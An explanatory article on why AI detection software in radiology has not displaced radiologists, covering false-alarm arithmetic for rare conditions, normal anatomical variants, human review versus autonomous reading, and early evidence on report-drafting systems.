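# Why AI that detects findings does not replace the expert: rare cases, normal variation and human oversight in medical imaging and similar work

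## What was predicted for radiologists, and what happened?

Radiology is the medical specialty that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A technologist operates the scanner, and a radiologist, who is a physician, interprets the images and writes a report for the doctor who requested them. Over the past decade, neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples, have come to match or outperform radiologists at detecting particular abnormalities. Yet the specialty has grown, and American and British hospitals are short of radiologists. The reasons are relevant to other work in which an expert looks for problems among mostly ordinary cases, such as screening retinas and cervical smears, reading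 electrocardiograms, or driving a car.

### One scan, two readers

In *Premature Autopsy*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient with unexplained weight loss who has a CT scan of the abdomen. He points out that the scan could show hundreds of different diagnoses, and that the referring doctor counts on the radiologist to see all of them.

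The radiologist needs the patient's history as well as the images, because the same appearance can mean different things in different people. Wachter recalls a chest radiologist in the early years of AIDS who would call a faint smudge on an X-ray normal in a straight man of 50, and a sign of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia in a gay man of 26. To judge whether a mass in the pancreas is cancer, the radiologist may also have to compare today's CT with an ultrasound from four months ago or an MRI from two years ago, allowing for the differences between the techniques. The radiologist then reports what the findings probably are and often what should be done about them. The professional role is to answer for any finding in the image, its meaning for this patient, and what should follow.

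A detector is software that answers one question, or a short fixed list of questions, about an image, such as whether a scan shows a mass in the pancreas. To build this one, developers collect thousands of scans that experts have marked as containing a mass or not, and adjust a neural network's internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks. The network gives each new scan a score, say between 0 and 1, and the software flags the scan if the score passes a threshold set by the developers. A patient with a healthy pancreas and a kidney tumour will get a low score, which is correct because the question was only about the pancreas.

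Miriam Bredella, a bone radiologist at New York University, told Wachter about a demonstration of a system for detecting arm fractures. The system found a break in the radius, one of the two forearm bones, but missed another an inch away in the ulna. The company's representative admitted that the training had not covered that.

### Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said, "I think we should stop training radiologists now." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, and thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.

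Hinton's forecast about performance and his advice about employment have fared differently. According to Knowable Magazine in 2026, he was right about performance, as radiologists now work beside software that matches or exceeds them, at least on the tasks for which developers built it. American medical students seem to have followed his advice for a while. In 2020, according to Wachter, graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology training posts. By 2024, the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

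The AI software did arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. The list had about 1,400 entries in early 2026 and 1,614 by September, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. The FDA authorised 18 AI-based devices in the year of Hinton's remark and 335 in 2025.

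These are counts of devices authorised for sale, and authorisation does not prove that a device benefits patients. All but 61 of the devices took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start, of 1,357 authorised AI devices. It found them for 34 (2.5%), according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. In radiology the share was 0.3%.

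Developers are also moving beyond narrow detectors. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI, the kind that composes text or images, but two companies are working on products that draft radiology reports. The FDA gave Aidoc's chest X-ray tool its "breakthrough" designation, which brings priority in review but no permission to sell, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

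### Numbers, vacancies and pay

The United States had 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Training also expanded, from 1,090 radiology residency positions in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. A separate count, of radiologists enrolled to treat patients on the federal Medicare programme, was 37,482 in 2023. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts growth of about 26%, to 47,119 by 2055, even if the number of training positions stays flat. Imaging use is projected to rise by 17% to 27% over the same period, depending on the type of scan, so the present shortage would persist, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*.

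Estimates of the American shortage vary by source. *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage*, by Medicus Healthcare Solutions, a staffing firm with an interest in the matter, cites a federal projection of 2,450 too few full-time radiologists in 2027 and a median of 188 days to fill a vacancy. Pay also suggests a shortage. Just the Salaries' *Radiologist Salary in the U.S.* reports an official median of $420,860 a year in May 2025, though this covers only 26,770 jobs, well short of the physician counts above, and so describes only part of the profession. The technologists who run the scanners are also scarce, at least in places. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay Area about 600 technologists below the number expected for a labour market of its size.

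Britain has fuller data, because every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College calculates that the country is 2,313 full-time consultants short, a gap of 32%, and expects the gap to reach 40% by 2030. The College is a professional body that campaigns for more posts, and it measures the shortfall against the staffing it considers safe and effective, not by counting vacancies. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share of the year before, so the need may be real but unfunded.

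In the census, three quarters of British departments say they now use AI, and one in five say it has reduced their workload. Of those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three quarters report no effect on workload. These answers suggest that AI has taken over rather little of the reading. That can't be inferred from radiologists' continued employment, because rising demand could have kept them employed by itself. Complex imaging in Britain has grown by 5.9% a year over five years and the workforce by 3.9%, so there would have been plenty left to do even if AI had taken over a good part of the reading.

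### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

One reason is arithmetic. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that a reader or system flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Developers can trade one for the other by moving the threshold, since a lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. Prevalence is the share of examined cases in which the condition is present. It depends on which patients are examined, so better software doesn't change it.

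Take a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%, and a condition present in 1 scan out of 1,000. Among 100,000 scans, 100 show the condition, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 do not show it, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those, which is 4,995. The radiologist therefore faces 5,090 alarms, of which fewer than 2 in 100 are true. In general,

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

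The same detector looks very different when the condition is common:

| Prevalence | True alarms per 100,000 scans | False alarms per 100,000 scans | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

In the bottom row, even perfect sensitivity would add only five true alarms and remove no false ones. For half the alarms to be true, specificity would have to rise to about 99.9%.

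A radiologist with the same two percentages and no other information would raise the same false alarms as a machine, but radiologists usually have other information. The 26-year-old man with the smudge on his X-ray belonged to a group in which the pneumonia was far more common, which in effect moved him up the table. A detector that receives only the image cannot make that adjustment.

Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that detection software can slow radiologists down because they must track down every detection and decide whether it is true (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

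### The long tail

Rare conditions matter because there are so many of them. The "long tail" means the many conditions or situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of cases. Suppose 500 conditions each appear in 1 scan out of 5,000 and never appear together. Then 1 scan in 10 contains one of them. A developer with 100,000 scans would find about 20 examples of each, which is little to train a detector on and hardly enough to test one, since missing one case in 20 lowers the measured sensitivity by five percentage points.

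Building a detector for every condition and running them all would cause false alarms to accumulate. If 100 detectors, each with a specificity of 95%, examine a scan with nothing wrong in it, they will raise five false alarms on average. If their errors are independent, fewer than 1 in 100 healthy scans will have no false alarms, and each detector would need a specificity of about 99.95% to leave 95% of healthy scans unflagged.

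Radiologists face the same large number of conditions and may also have seen few examples of each. Langlotz has argued for the long-tail hypothesis that radiologists keep an advantage with these conditions because they can learn from few examples.

### Who looks at the image

The harm a detector's errors do depends on who sees the image before the result takes effect. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every case first, which means all 100,000 scans for the detector just described. Software then saves labour only if it makes each review quicker or removes a second one. Wachter describes a Swedish breast screening trial of about 80,000 women that removed the second review for mammograms the AI judged benign, so one radiologist signed off each of these instead of the usual two. The radiologists' reading load fell by 44%, although a person still looked at every image.

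Referral goes further because the system settles some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. If the detector cleared every scan it did not flag, radiologists would read 5,090 scans instead of 100,000. Five patients with the condition would get an all-clear that nobody had checked. So would any of the other 94,905 patients who had a different problem that the detector could not report, such as a kidney tumour.

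An autonomous reading takes effect without anyone having looked at the image. Under referral, only the cases the system settles get autonomous readings, while in a fully autonomous service, where the law permits one, all cases do. In the example above, a fully autonomous service would also send 4,995 people without the condition for further tests or treatment. One such service is LumineticsCore, which checks retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

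### An explanation to test

Radiology has a lot of capable software, but it has displaced few radiologists. The explanation most worth testing has three parts. The first is that each detector covers a narrow set of findings, while the radiologist is responsible for the whole image. The second is that normal bodies vary, and a detector trained on one disease may lack the knowledge to recognise a harmless oddity. The third is that rare cases add up, so a reader who could handle only the common ones would fail too many patients.

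Regulation, rather than the technology, may explain some of the narrowness of AI tools. Wachter notes that American companies must seek a separate approval for each diagnosis, which can cost more than $1 million and take many months. The long-tail explanation could also be proved wrong. If AI proved better than specialists at rare findings as well as common ones, the long tail would be a reason to give it more of the work.

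## How much of the job does a detector cover?

Tests of AI against radiologists usually cover one or a few diseases. Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, objected that such tests "dramatically oversimplify what radiologists do". He accepted that a program that diagnosed common chest conditions as well as a chest specialist would be a major step forward, especially for regions without specialists. But radiologists also train to detect uncommon diseases, such as sickle cell disease and post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder, an overgrowth of white blood cells that can follow an organ transplant. Medical students are taught that hoofbeats usually mean horses, not zebras, where zebras stand for rare diseases. Langlotz thought AI was impressive with common diseases but "a long way from recognizing zebras". As a radiologist he had an interest in that conclusion,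 though he also held stock options in several AI companies.

### The catalogue behind the argument

Langlotz cited the Radiology Gamuts Ontology to show how long the tail is. It contains almost 20,000 terms for diseases and their appearances on images, with more than 50,000 cause-and-effect links between them. In computing, an ontology is a list of the things in a field and the relations between them, in a form that software can use. A gamut is a radiologist's list of the conditions that could explain one appearance.

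Filice and Kahn (2021), in *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*, count 16,912 concepts in the catalogue. Adding its 2,957 synonyms would bring the total close to Langlotz's figure. The catalogue also has 55,564 causal relations, each linking a condition to something it may cause. Thickened folds in the stomach lining, for example, have 48 possible causes, including swollen veins and Ménétrier disease, a rare overgrowth of the lining.

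The catalogue lists 9,266 diseases but only 1,432 appearances across diagnostic radiology, and 2,958 diseases but only 286 appearances in the chest. Even software that detected every appearance would therefore leave much of the diagnosis to do. For example, if it reliably found thickened stomach folds, the radiologist would still have 48 possible causes to consider.

These counts need caution because the catalogue includes treatments as well as diseases, and it gives a condition one entry whether it turns up daily or once in a career. An image reader who knew only the few hundred most common conditions might manage with most patients. The catalogue also doesn't prove that radiologists know everything in it. Much of this knowledge was already in reference books of gamuts, which radiologists presumably bought because they couldn't remember all the lists. The catalogue supports Langlotz's claim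 that the job is broad, but his claim that humans handle rare conditions better needs a different kind of evidence.

### What authorised products cover

Compared with other authorised software, a2z-Unified-Triage covers a broad range of conditions. It checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for seven urgent conditions at once, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025). Three are inflammations, of the gallbladder, the pancreas and small pouches in the bowel wall. The others are a blocked small bowel, a kidney swollen with urine, air that has escaped into the abdomen, and an unruptured bulge in the main artery. No company had previously offered AI triage in the United States for five of the seven.

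The device moves a suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's list, but the radiologist still has to read it. American hospitals perform more than 20 million of these scans a year, for many reasons. None of the seven conditions is a tumour, so the software would offer little to Wachter's patient with unexplained weight loss, whose doctor would be worried about cancer.

Qure.ai has 26 FDA-cleared indications, or authorised uses, across nine X-ray and CT products, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. The latest of the nine, qXR-Detect, marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray and sorts them into six categories: lung, the lining around the lung, the heart and the centre of the chest, bone, hardware, and other findings. These categories cover most of the image, but a box labelled "bone" could mark a fracture, a tumour or an old scar.

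Existing software can detect more than its American clearances cover. Manufacturers often strip down their products for the US market and seek clearance only for narrow tasks, according to a petition described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The petitioners want the FDA to relax its rules, so they have a reason to emphasize this. But Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* also reports that Qure.ai, Aidoc and others have models that detect hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists on speed and accuracy in benchmark tests. Some of the gap between seven conditions and several thousand could therefore close without better technology.

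### Why fifty detectors do not make a reader

A hospital could try to close the gap by buying more detectors. Suppose it runs 50 of them on every scan, each with a specificity of 95%, and suppose their errors are independent. A healthy patient gets through one detector without a false alarm 95% of the time, and through all 50 only 0.95⁵⁰ of the time, which is about 8%. The other 92% of healthy patients get at least one false alarm. With a specificity of 99% the figure is still 39%. For *n* detectors,

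share of healthy patients with a false alarm = 1 − specificityⁿ.

Real detectors are not independent, because they all run on the same image. A metal hip, a scar from old surgery or a patient who moved during the scan may set off several at once. Detectors trained on the same hospitals' scans may make the same mistakes, and some cover findings that overlap, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lung. When errors coincide, fewer healthy patients get a false alarm, but each of those patients gets more of them. The table shows how much this could matter for 50 detectors.

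| Where the errors fall | Healthy patients with a false alarm (95% specificity) | Healthy patients with a false alarm (99% specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same patients | 5% | 1% |
| Independently | 92% | 39% |
| On different patients, as far as possible | 100% | 50% |

The average number of false alarms per healthy patient is the same in every row, 2.5 at the lower specificity and 0.5 at the higher, because the detectors' individual averages add up whether or not their errors are linked. Real sets of detectors probably fall between the first two rows. To find out where, a hospital would have to run the whole set on the same healthy patients, because the specificities that manufacturers publish aren't enough to work it out.

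Higher thresholds would reduce the false alarms. Northwestern University's hospitals use software that checks X-rays for unexpected collapsed lungs. Its specificity was 99.9% across almost 98,000 X-rays, according to Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy*. Fifty independent detectors with that specificity would together raise a false alarm on about 5% of healthy patients. But the software's sensitivity was 72.7%, so it missed more than a quarter of the cases it was meant to find.

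Each alarm also takes time. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* timed radiologists reading mammograms with detection software in ordinary practice. Each extra mark was associated with a 4.35% longer reading, so a typical 120-second reading became 125.2 seconds with one mark. If marks from the 50 detectors took as long, an average of 2.5 false ones would lengthen each reading by about 11%. The study could not confirm that the radiologists spent the extra time on the marks. American radiologists bought a great deal of this mammography software, but Langlotz cites evidence that it had no appreciable effect on their accuracy, perhaps because so many false alarms taught them to pay less attention.

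Someone must also combine the results from different tools. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT for which one tool writes its findings into the image archive, a second posts a risk score to its own list, and a third requires a separate login. Each has its own definition of "urgent". Lior Eshel, whose company sells a platform for managing such tools, says a hospital's second tool brings a smaller gain than its first and adds another stream of alerts.

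A platform can show all the detectors' results on one screen, but a diagnosis also requires interpreting them together. A radiologist who sees enlarged lymph nodes and an enlarged spleen will consider lymphoma, because one disease would explain both. Two detectors that each look for one of these findings will report two abnormalities without connecting them.

### What falls outside the question

An incidental finding is an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, mentions a lesion in the upper arm bone that shows up on a chest X-ray. The referring doctor asked about the chest, and a lung detector does not report findings in the arm. The radiologist, who may not be a bone specialist, has to notice the lesion and decide whether it is worth pursuing. Langlotz thinks software that ranks possible diagnoses could help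 at that point, but found no published evidence that it saves time.

Researchers have built programs that measure things radiologists generally leave out of their reports, including calcium in the heart's arteries on ordinary chest CTs, muscle loss on abdominal CTs, and bone density on chest X-rays. Langlotz expects checking and reporting these extra findings to add about 2% to the time radiologists spend interpreting CTs and X-rays.

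Earlier scans can answer questions that a single image cannot. A small lump in the lung that has not changed for several years is much less worrying than one that has doubled in size since spring, but a detector that receives only today's scan will give both the same score. The usefulness of a finding also depends on the clinical question. If an oncologist wants to know whether chemotherapy is working, "tumour present" is correct but does not help.

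Some of the work comes before the scan. For many scans, a radiologist chooses the protocol, which sets details such as the area to cover and whether to inject a dye that makes blood vessels and tumours stand out. The wrong protocol may produce an image that doesn't show the disease, so no detector could find it there. The choice is not trivial, because a typical department carries out more than 50 types of imaging study on any given day, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. But choosing the protocol may be easier to automate than reading the scans. Langlotz cites work in which software could have chosen the protocol for 69% of studies with 95% accuracy.

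Radiologists also advise other doctors on which test to order, answer technologists' questions during a scan, and phone when they see something urgent. Langlotz assumes AI could save 30% of the time spent on several of these conversations, but he had no published measurements to base this on.

### How much of the day goes on reading images

In autumn 2012, Deljit Dhanoa and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had an observer follow 14 staff radiologists at three Vancouver-area hospitals for about 154 hours in total. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, which is the figure people usually quote. They spent another 12.7% on protocols and 7.1% on personal time. The remaining 43.8% included supervising scans, image-guided procedures, teaching, meetings, consulting with physicians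 and caring for patients. Other staff interrupted them six times an hour on average.

Works in Progress used this figure to argue that radiologists spend most of their time on things other than diagnosis. Two commenters objected. One, at Understanding AI, pointed out that the researchers had followed only hospital staff, while many radiologists now work entirely from home and have almost no contact with patients and little with other doctors. The other, at Works in Progress, added up the time spent talking to colleagues and got 17.8%. Most of the rest was teaching and procedures, which many radiologists do not do.

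The objections are fair. The Vancouver data come from a small sample of fourteen people in 2012, and other estimates are much higher. Langlotz combined the data with observations of a trainee brain specialist and estimated that performing and interpreting studies took 66.7% of the working day, though his category includes procedures. Jeff Chang, who co-founded a company that sells reporting software, told Imaging Technology News that reporting used to take 75% to 80%.

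Interpreting images may be nearly the whole job for a radiologist who works from home. If only their other duties protected radiologists from replacement, remote readers would be the most at risk. The argument that the job is too broad for a detector is stronger when it rests on the variety of things that can appear in an image, because every radiologist faces that variety.

Langlotz also estimates, task by task, how much of radiologists' working time AI would save within five years. He arrives at 33% fewer hours, with a range of 14% to 49%. Detectors contribute little to this. He assumes they will save 5% of interpretation time for X-rays and none for other scans, where the time lost to false alarms cancels the gain. Most of the saving comes from software that reads some X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist, and from report-drafting software, which he expects to save 20% of interpretation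 time. Many of the inputs are his own judgement, and he expects growth in imaging to add more work than AI saves.

### Software that drafts the whole report

The drafting systems are vision-language models, which combine a network that processes images with a language model. They write the findings in sentences, as a radiologist would, instead of answering a fixed list of questions. The radiologist then edits and signs the draft.

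*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Harrison.ai built a radiology model. The developers began with a language model and trained it further on radiology reports so that it learned the specialty's vocabulary and conventions. They then trained an image network on about six million pairs of images and reports to match each image with its true description and reject false ones. The false descriptions are obviously wrong at first, but later ones may differ from the true description by a single word, such as "left" for "right". Finally, they trained the combined model to answer questions about real cases, including questions that required comparison with earlier scans.

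The developers gave the model extra examples of under-represented conditions so that it would not favour the common ones. It accepts the patient's history and earlier images along with the new ones. It covers mammograms and X-rays of the chest, abdomen, spine, pelvis and limbs, but not CT or MRI.

Two of its competitors are Aidoc, which makes First Read, and Cognita, which belongs to the large American practice Radiology Partners. All three companies have breakthrough designations. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised any drafting system for sale by late June 2026, though radiologists were already using them in approved research studies. First Read was still investigational at the end of November. Its designation covers detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, far fewer than its drafts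 can contain.

### Tests of the drafting systems

One of the better tests took place at Northwestern University, where engineers and doctors had built their own system. Over five months ending in April 2024, radiologists there read nearly 24,000 X-rays during ordinary work, half of them with a draft report written by AI. They took an average of 160 seconds with a draft and 189 without, and reviewers who compared 800 of the cases found no difference in accuracy. Jonathan Huang and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open*, according to Morton's article *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. The saving was modest, and the people who measured it had also built the system.

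The figures for Cognita are larger and come from its owner. When it announced the purchase, Radiology Partners (2025) described tests with more than 100 radiologists and 95,000 X-rays and head CTs. It reported that 87% to 98% of the drafts needed "one or fewer clinically significant edits". A draft with one clinically significant error can meet that standard. In March 2026 the company cited preliminary internal data showing an 18% gain in efficiency and improvements in detection of 16% to 65%, depending on the finding (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*).

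By December Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Radiology Partners' technology division, was citing efficiency gains of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports. She put the average improvement in detection at 40%, according to Hall's *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (2026). A rise in detection is hard to judge without knowing how false alarms changed.

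Aidoc released a comparison of radiology reports written with and without First Read AI at the radiology congress in November 2026. Independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which radiologists had used the software. They found disagreements likely to matter to the patient in 2.4% of the CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. If the software caused the difference, it prevented about 20 such disagreements per 1,000 CTs and 15 per 1,000 X-rays.

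That would be a worthwhile gain, and the blinding makes it more credible than the companies' usual figures. But Aidoc itself calls the study preliminary, and the comparison is fair only if the two groups had similar patients and similarly skilled radiologists. The study also compares radiologists with the software to radiologists without it, so it cannot show how good the drafts would be if nobody corrected them.

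### Does drafting answer the objection?

The objection that detectors cover too little of the job applies much less to the drafting systems. These can mention an incidental finding that no one thought to build a detector for, and some also use earlier scans and the patient's history. Louis Blankemeier, who runs Cognita, told Palmer that such systems will pick up critical, rarer findings that single-purpose products don't cover. They do not choose the scan protocol or call the surgeon, but other software may help with those tasks.

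It is much harder to show that a draft is reliable on everything it can mention. Developers of a detector can test its one finding on a few hundred cases. A drafting system may report thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a change since the last scan, and Blankemeier says that testing every one "would be infeasible". Large studies do not solve this problem, because a condition that appears in 1 scan out of 5,000 would turn up only about four times in 20,000 cases. Whether First Read caught or missed all four would not visibly change Aidoc's percentages.

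Outside evaluators have found weaknesses. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally poor at measuring and precisely locating findings, and sometimes report things that are not there. She also worries that radiologists will accept mediocre drafts. The models vary a good deal, partly because some were trained on data from emergency rooms and others on data from outpatient centres. In a 2025 evaluation by the American College of Radiology and the hospital group Mass General Brigham, reviewers rated 65.4% of drafts by Harrison.ai's previous model clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

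Harrison.ai tested its newer model on mock papers that the company had assembled to imitate the British radiologists' qualifying exam. The current exam includes only abnormal X-rays. The best version of the system, which can consult the company's other models, passed 10 of 16 papers, as marked by another language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed none, but Harrison.ai had turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude to very short answers. Both models have since been superseded.

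An older form of the exam, which the Royal College of Radiologists retired in 2025, had roughly equal numbers of normal and abnormal X-rays and required 27 correct answers out of 30. On 70 papers in this form, the same version passed only 11, while the plain model, used without the others, passed 17. Mall and colleagues attribute the difference to the more elaborate system's tendency to describe X-rays in detail, which loses marks when the X-ray is normal.

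## Why is it hard to recognise a normal image?

Many adults' X-rays show something a detailed report could mention, such as a hardened artery, a worn joint or a healed rib fracture. A reader who calls such an image normal has decided that none of it matters for this patient.

### Normal for this patient

Doctors have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that what is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may differ from what is normal for a healthy young one. The reason for the X-ray matters too, since a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray.

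The CT may be necessary because some lung cancers do not show on an X-ray. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, studied 5,722 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in Sheffield. Lung cancer was found in 92 of the patients. When a chest radiologist reviewed their X-rays, the abnormality was visible in only 75. In the other 17, nothing in the image would have justified a CT scan, but the patient's history might have.

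A detector has no concept of normal beyond its list of findings. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, had to construct one for a commercial product that scores ten chest abnormalities from 0 to 100. They defined

normality = 100 − the highest of the ten abnormality scores.

The researchers then ran the software on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Even at a cautious threshold, it classified one X-ray as normal despite a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan had confirmed and all three of the study's radiologists considered urgent. The closest finding on the software's list was a widening of the central chest, which it checks for only higher up, so the X-ray met its definition of normal.

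### Harmless things that look like disease

A normal variant is a harmless difference in anatomy that can look like disease. There are enough of them to fill a standard reference book, Theodore Keats's *Atlas of Normal Roentgen Variants That May Simulate Disease*. Some people have an extra rib at the base of the neck, and some have a small extra bone in the ankle, called an accessory ossicle, which can look like a chip broken off a neighbouring bone. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared fracture-detection software with radiologists' reports on 2,317 examinations in Budapest. The software's results and the reports differed 326 times, often over variants such as accessory ossicles.

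Normal X-rays of children's bones are even harder to recognise. A growing bone has a plate of cartilage near its end, and because cartilage barely shows on an X-ray, the plate appears as a dark line across the bone, much like a fracture. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such structures in the hip can mislead even experienced children's radiologists. The study's model wrongly reported a fracture in 5 of 56 unbroken hips at a hospital whose images had not been used to train it.

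Confusing a normal variant with a fracture can do grave harm. *Unossified Membranous Strips of the Parietal Bone Mimicking a Fracture* describes a one-month-old boy with a swollen scalp whose doctors suspected abuse. An X-ray showed what looked like a skull fracture, but the dark line was a strip of bone that had not yet hardened, which is normal at that age. Variants in infants' leg bones can also resemble fractures that are highly specific to abuse. *Can metaphyseal variations in the distal femurs and proximal tibias be distinguished* points out that doctors who miss a real fracture may send the child back to be hurt again, and that a false alarm may take a child away from innocent parents.

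In older patients, the difficulty more often comes from wear and medical history. Vertebrae become slightly wedge-shaped with age, and scars from tuberculosis can remain in the lung decades after the infection has gone. After an operation, the radiologist has to know what the surgeon did and when. A little air under the diaphragm is expected the day after abdominal surgery, but in someone who has just arrived with severe stomach pain, it suggests a perforated bowel.

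Some misleading shapes come from the surface of the body or from the scan itself. If a patient lies on a fold of skin, the fold can cast a line that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. A nipple can cast a round shadow that looks like a small tumour. Movement during a CT scan can blur or double the edge of a bone so that it looks broken. This is an example of an artefact, a feature produced by the imaging process and not by the patient's anatomy.

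### What sets off false alarms

Maiter and colleagues examined the false alarms from Samsung software that looks for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. The software wrongly flagged 943 of the Sheffield X-rays. Normal or variant anatomy accounted for 69.9% of these, other diseases for 31.2% and technical factors for 4.8%, with some overlap. The software had marked the ends of first ribs, a nipple, a pacemaker, an old rib fracture and a breast implant. Radiologists had reported only 7.8% of the 943 as abnormal. If every flag had led to a CT scan, 999 patients would have been scanned and 61% of the cancers found. Using the radiologists' reports instead would have meant scanning 171 patients and finding 66% of the cancers.

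The training data may explain some of this. Samsung's developers trained the software on 17,210 X-rays from a single South Korean hospital, each classed as either normal or showing a cancerous nodule. They had no third group for harmless scars or other lung diseases, and the published account did not make clear what counted as "normal". The software also had no access to earlier images, whereas 58.5% of the radiologists' reports mentioned a comparison with one.

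The Sheffield X-rays date from 2020 and 2021, but the problem has persisted in other products. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* reports that three of them made between 65 and 147 false detections per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the human first readers. All three also detected more of the suspected cancers than the human readers did.

Mathew, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software*, tested a product designed to detect collapsed vertebrae on CT scans taken for other reasons. It measures each vertebra's height at the front, middle and back, and flags the bone if one of these heights is much shorter than another. Radiologists usually also compare a vertebra with the ones above and below. The software therefore flags a bone with a slight natural wedge as broken, even when a radiologist would consider it normal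 because its neighbours have the same shape.

The software flagged 395 of 590 patients when its threshold was a 20% loss of vertebral height. Natural or arthritic wedging explained the false alarms in 146 patients, irregular vertebral surfaces in 43, the edge of the image in 36 and a curved spine in 7. Raising the threshold to 25% cut the number flagged to 137, but sensitivity fell from 92% to 78%. The radiologists' original reports had missed 68 of the 150 fractures, and the software found 60 of those at the 20% threshold.

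The causes of false alarms vary by body part. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* attributes 6 of 14 false alarms for neck fractures to wear and thin bones, 3 to old fractures and 3 to artefacts. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, about two thirds of the 304 false marks were on specks of calcium or patches of denser tissue, and only 7.6% were on normal tissue. Calcium specks can be an early sign of cancer, so marking them is more excusable than marking a pacemaker.

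### Where researchers draw the line

Developers who want software to clear normal X-rays have to decide how it should treat these harmless findings. Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen have tried two approaches. In a 2023 study, they counted an X-ray as normal only if it had no abnormal findings, including chronic changes and anatomical variants. Of 1,529 X-rays from four Danish hospitals, 429 met that standard. The AI cleared 120 of them, or 7.8% of all the X-rays, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023).

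The AI also cleared ten X-rays that the specialists had classed as abnormal. In nine of them the findings were trivial, such as an extra neck rib or slight wear in the spine, and counted as errors only because the definition was strict. The tenth showed a faint pneumonia, which the hospital's report had also missed.

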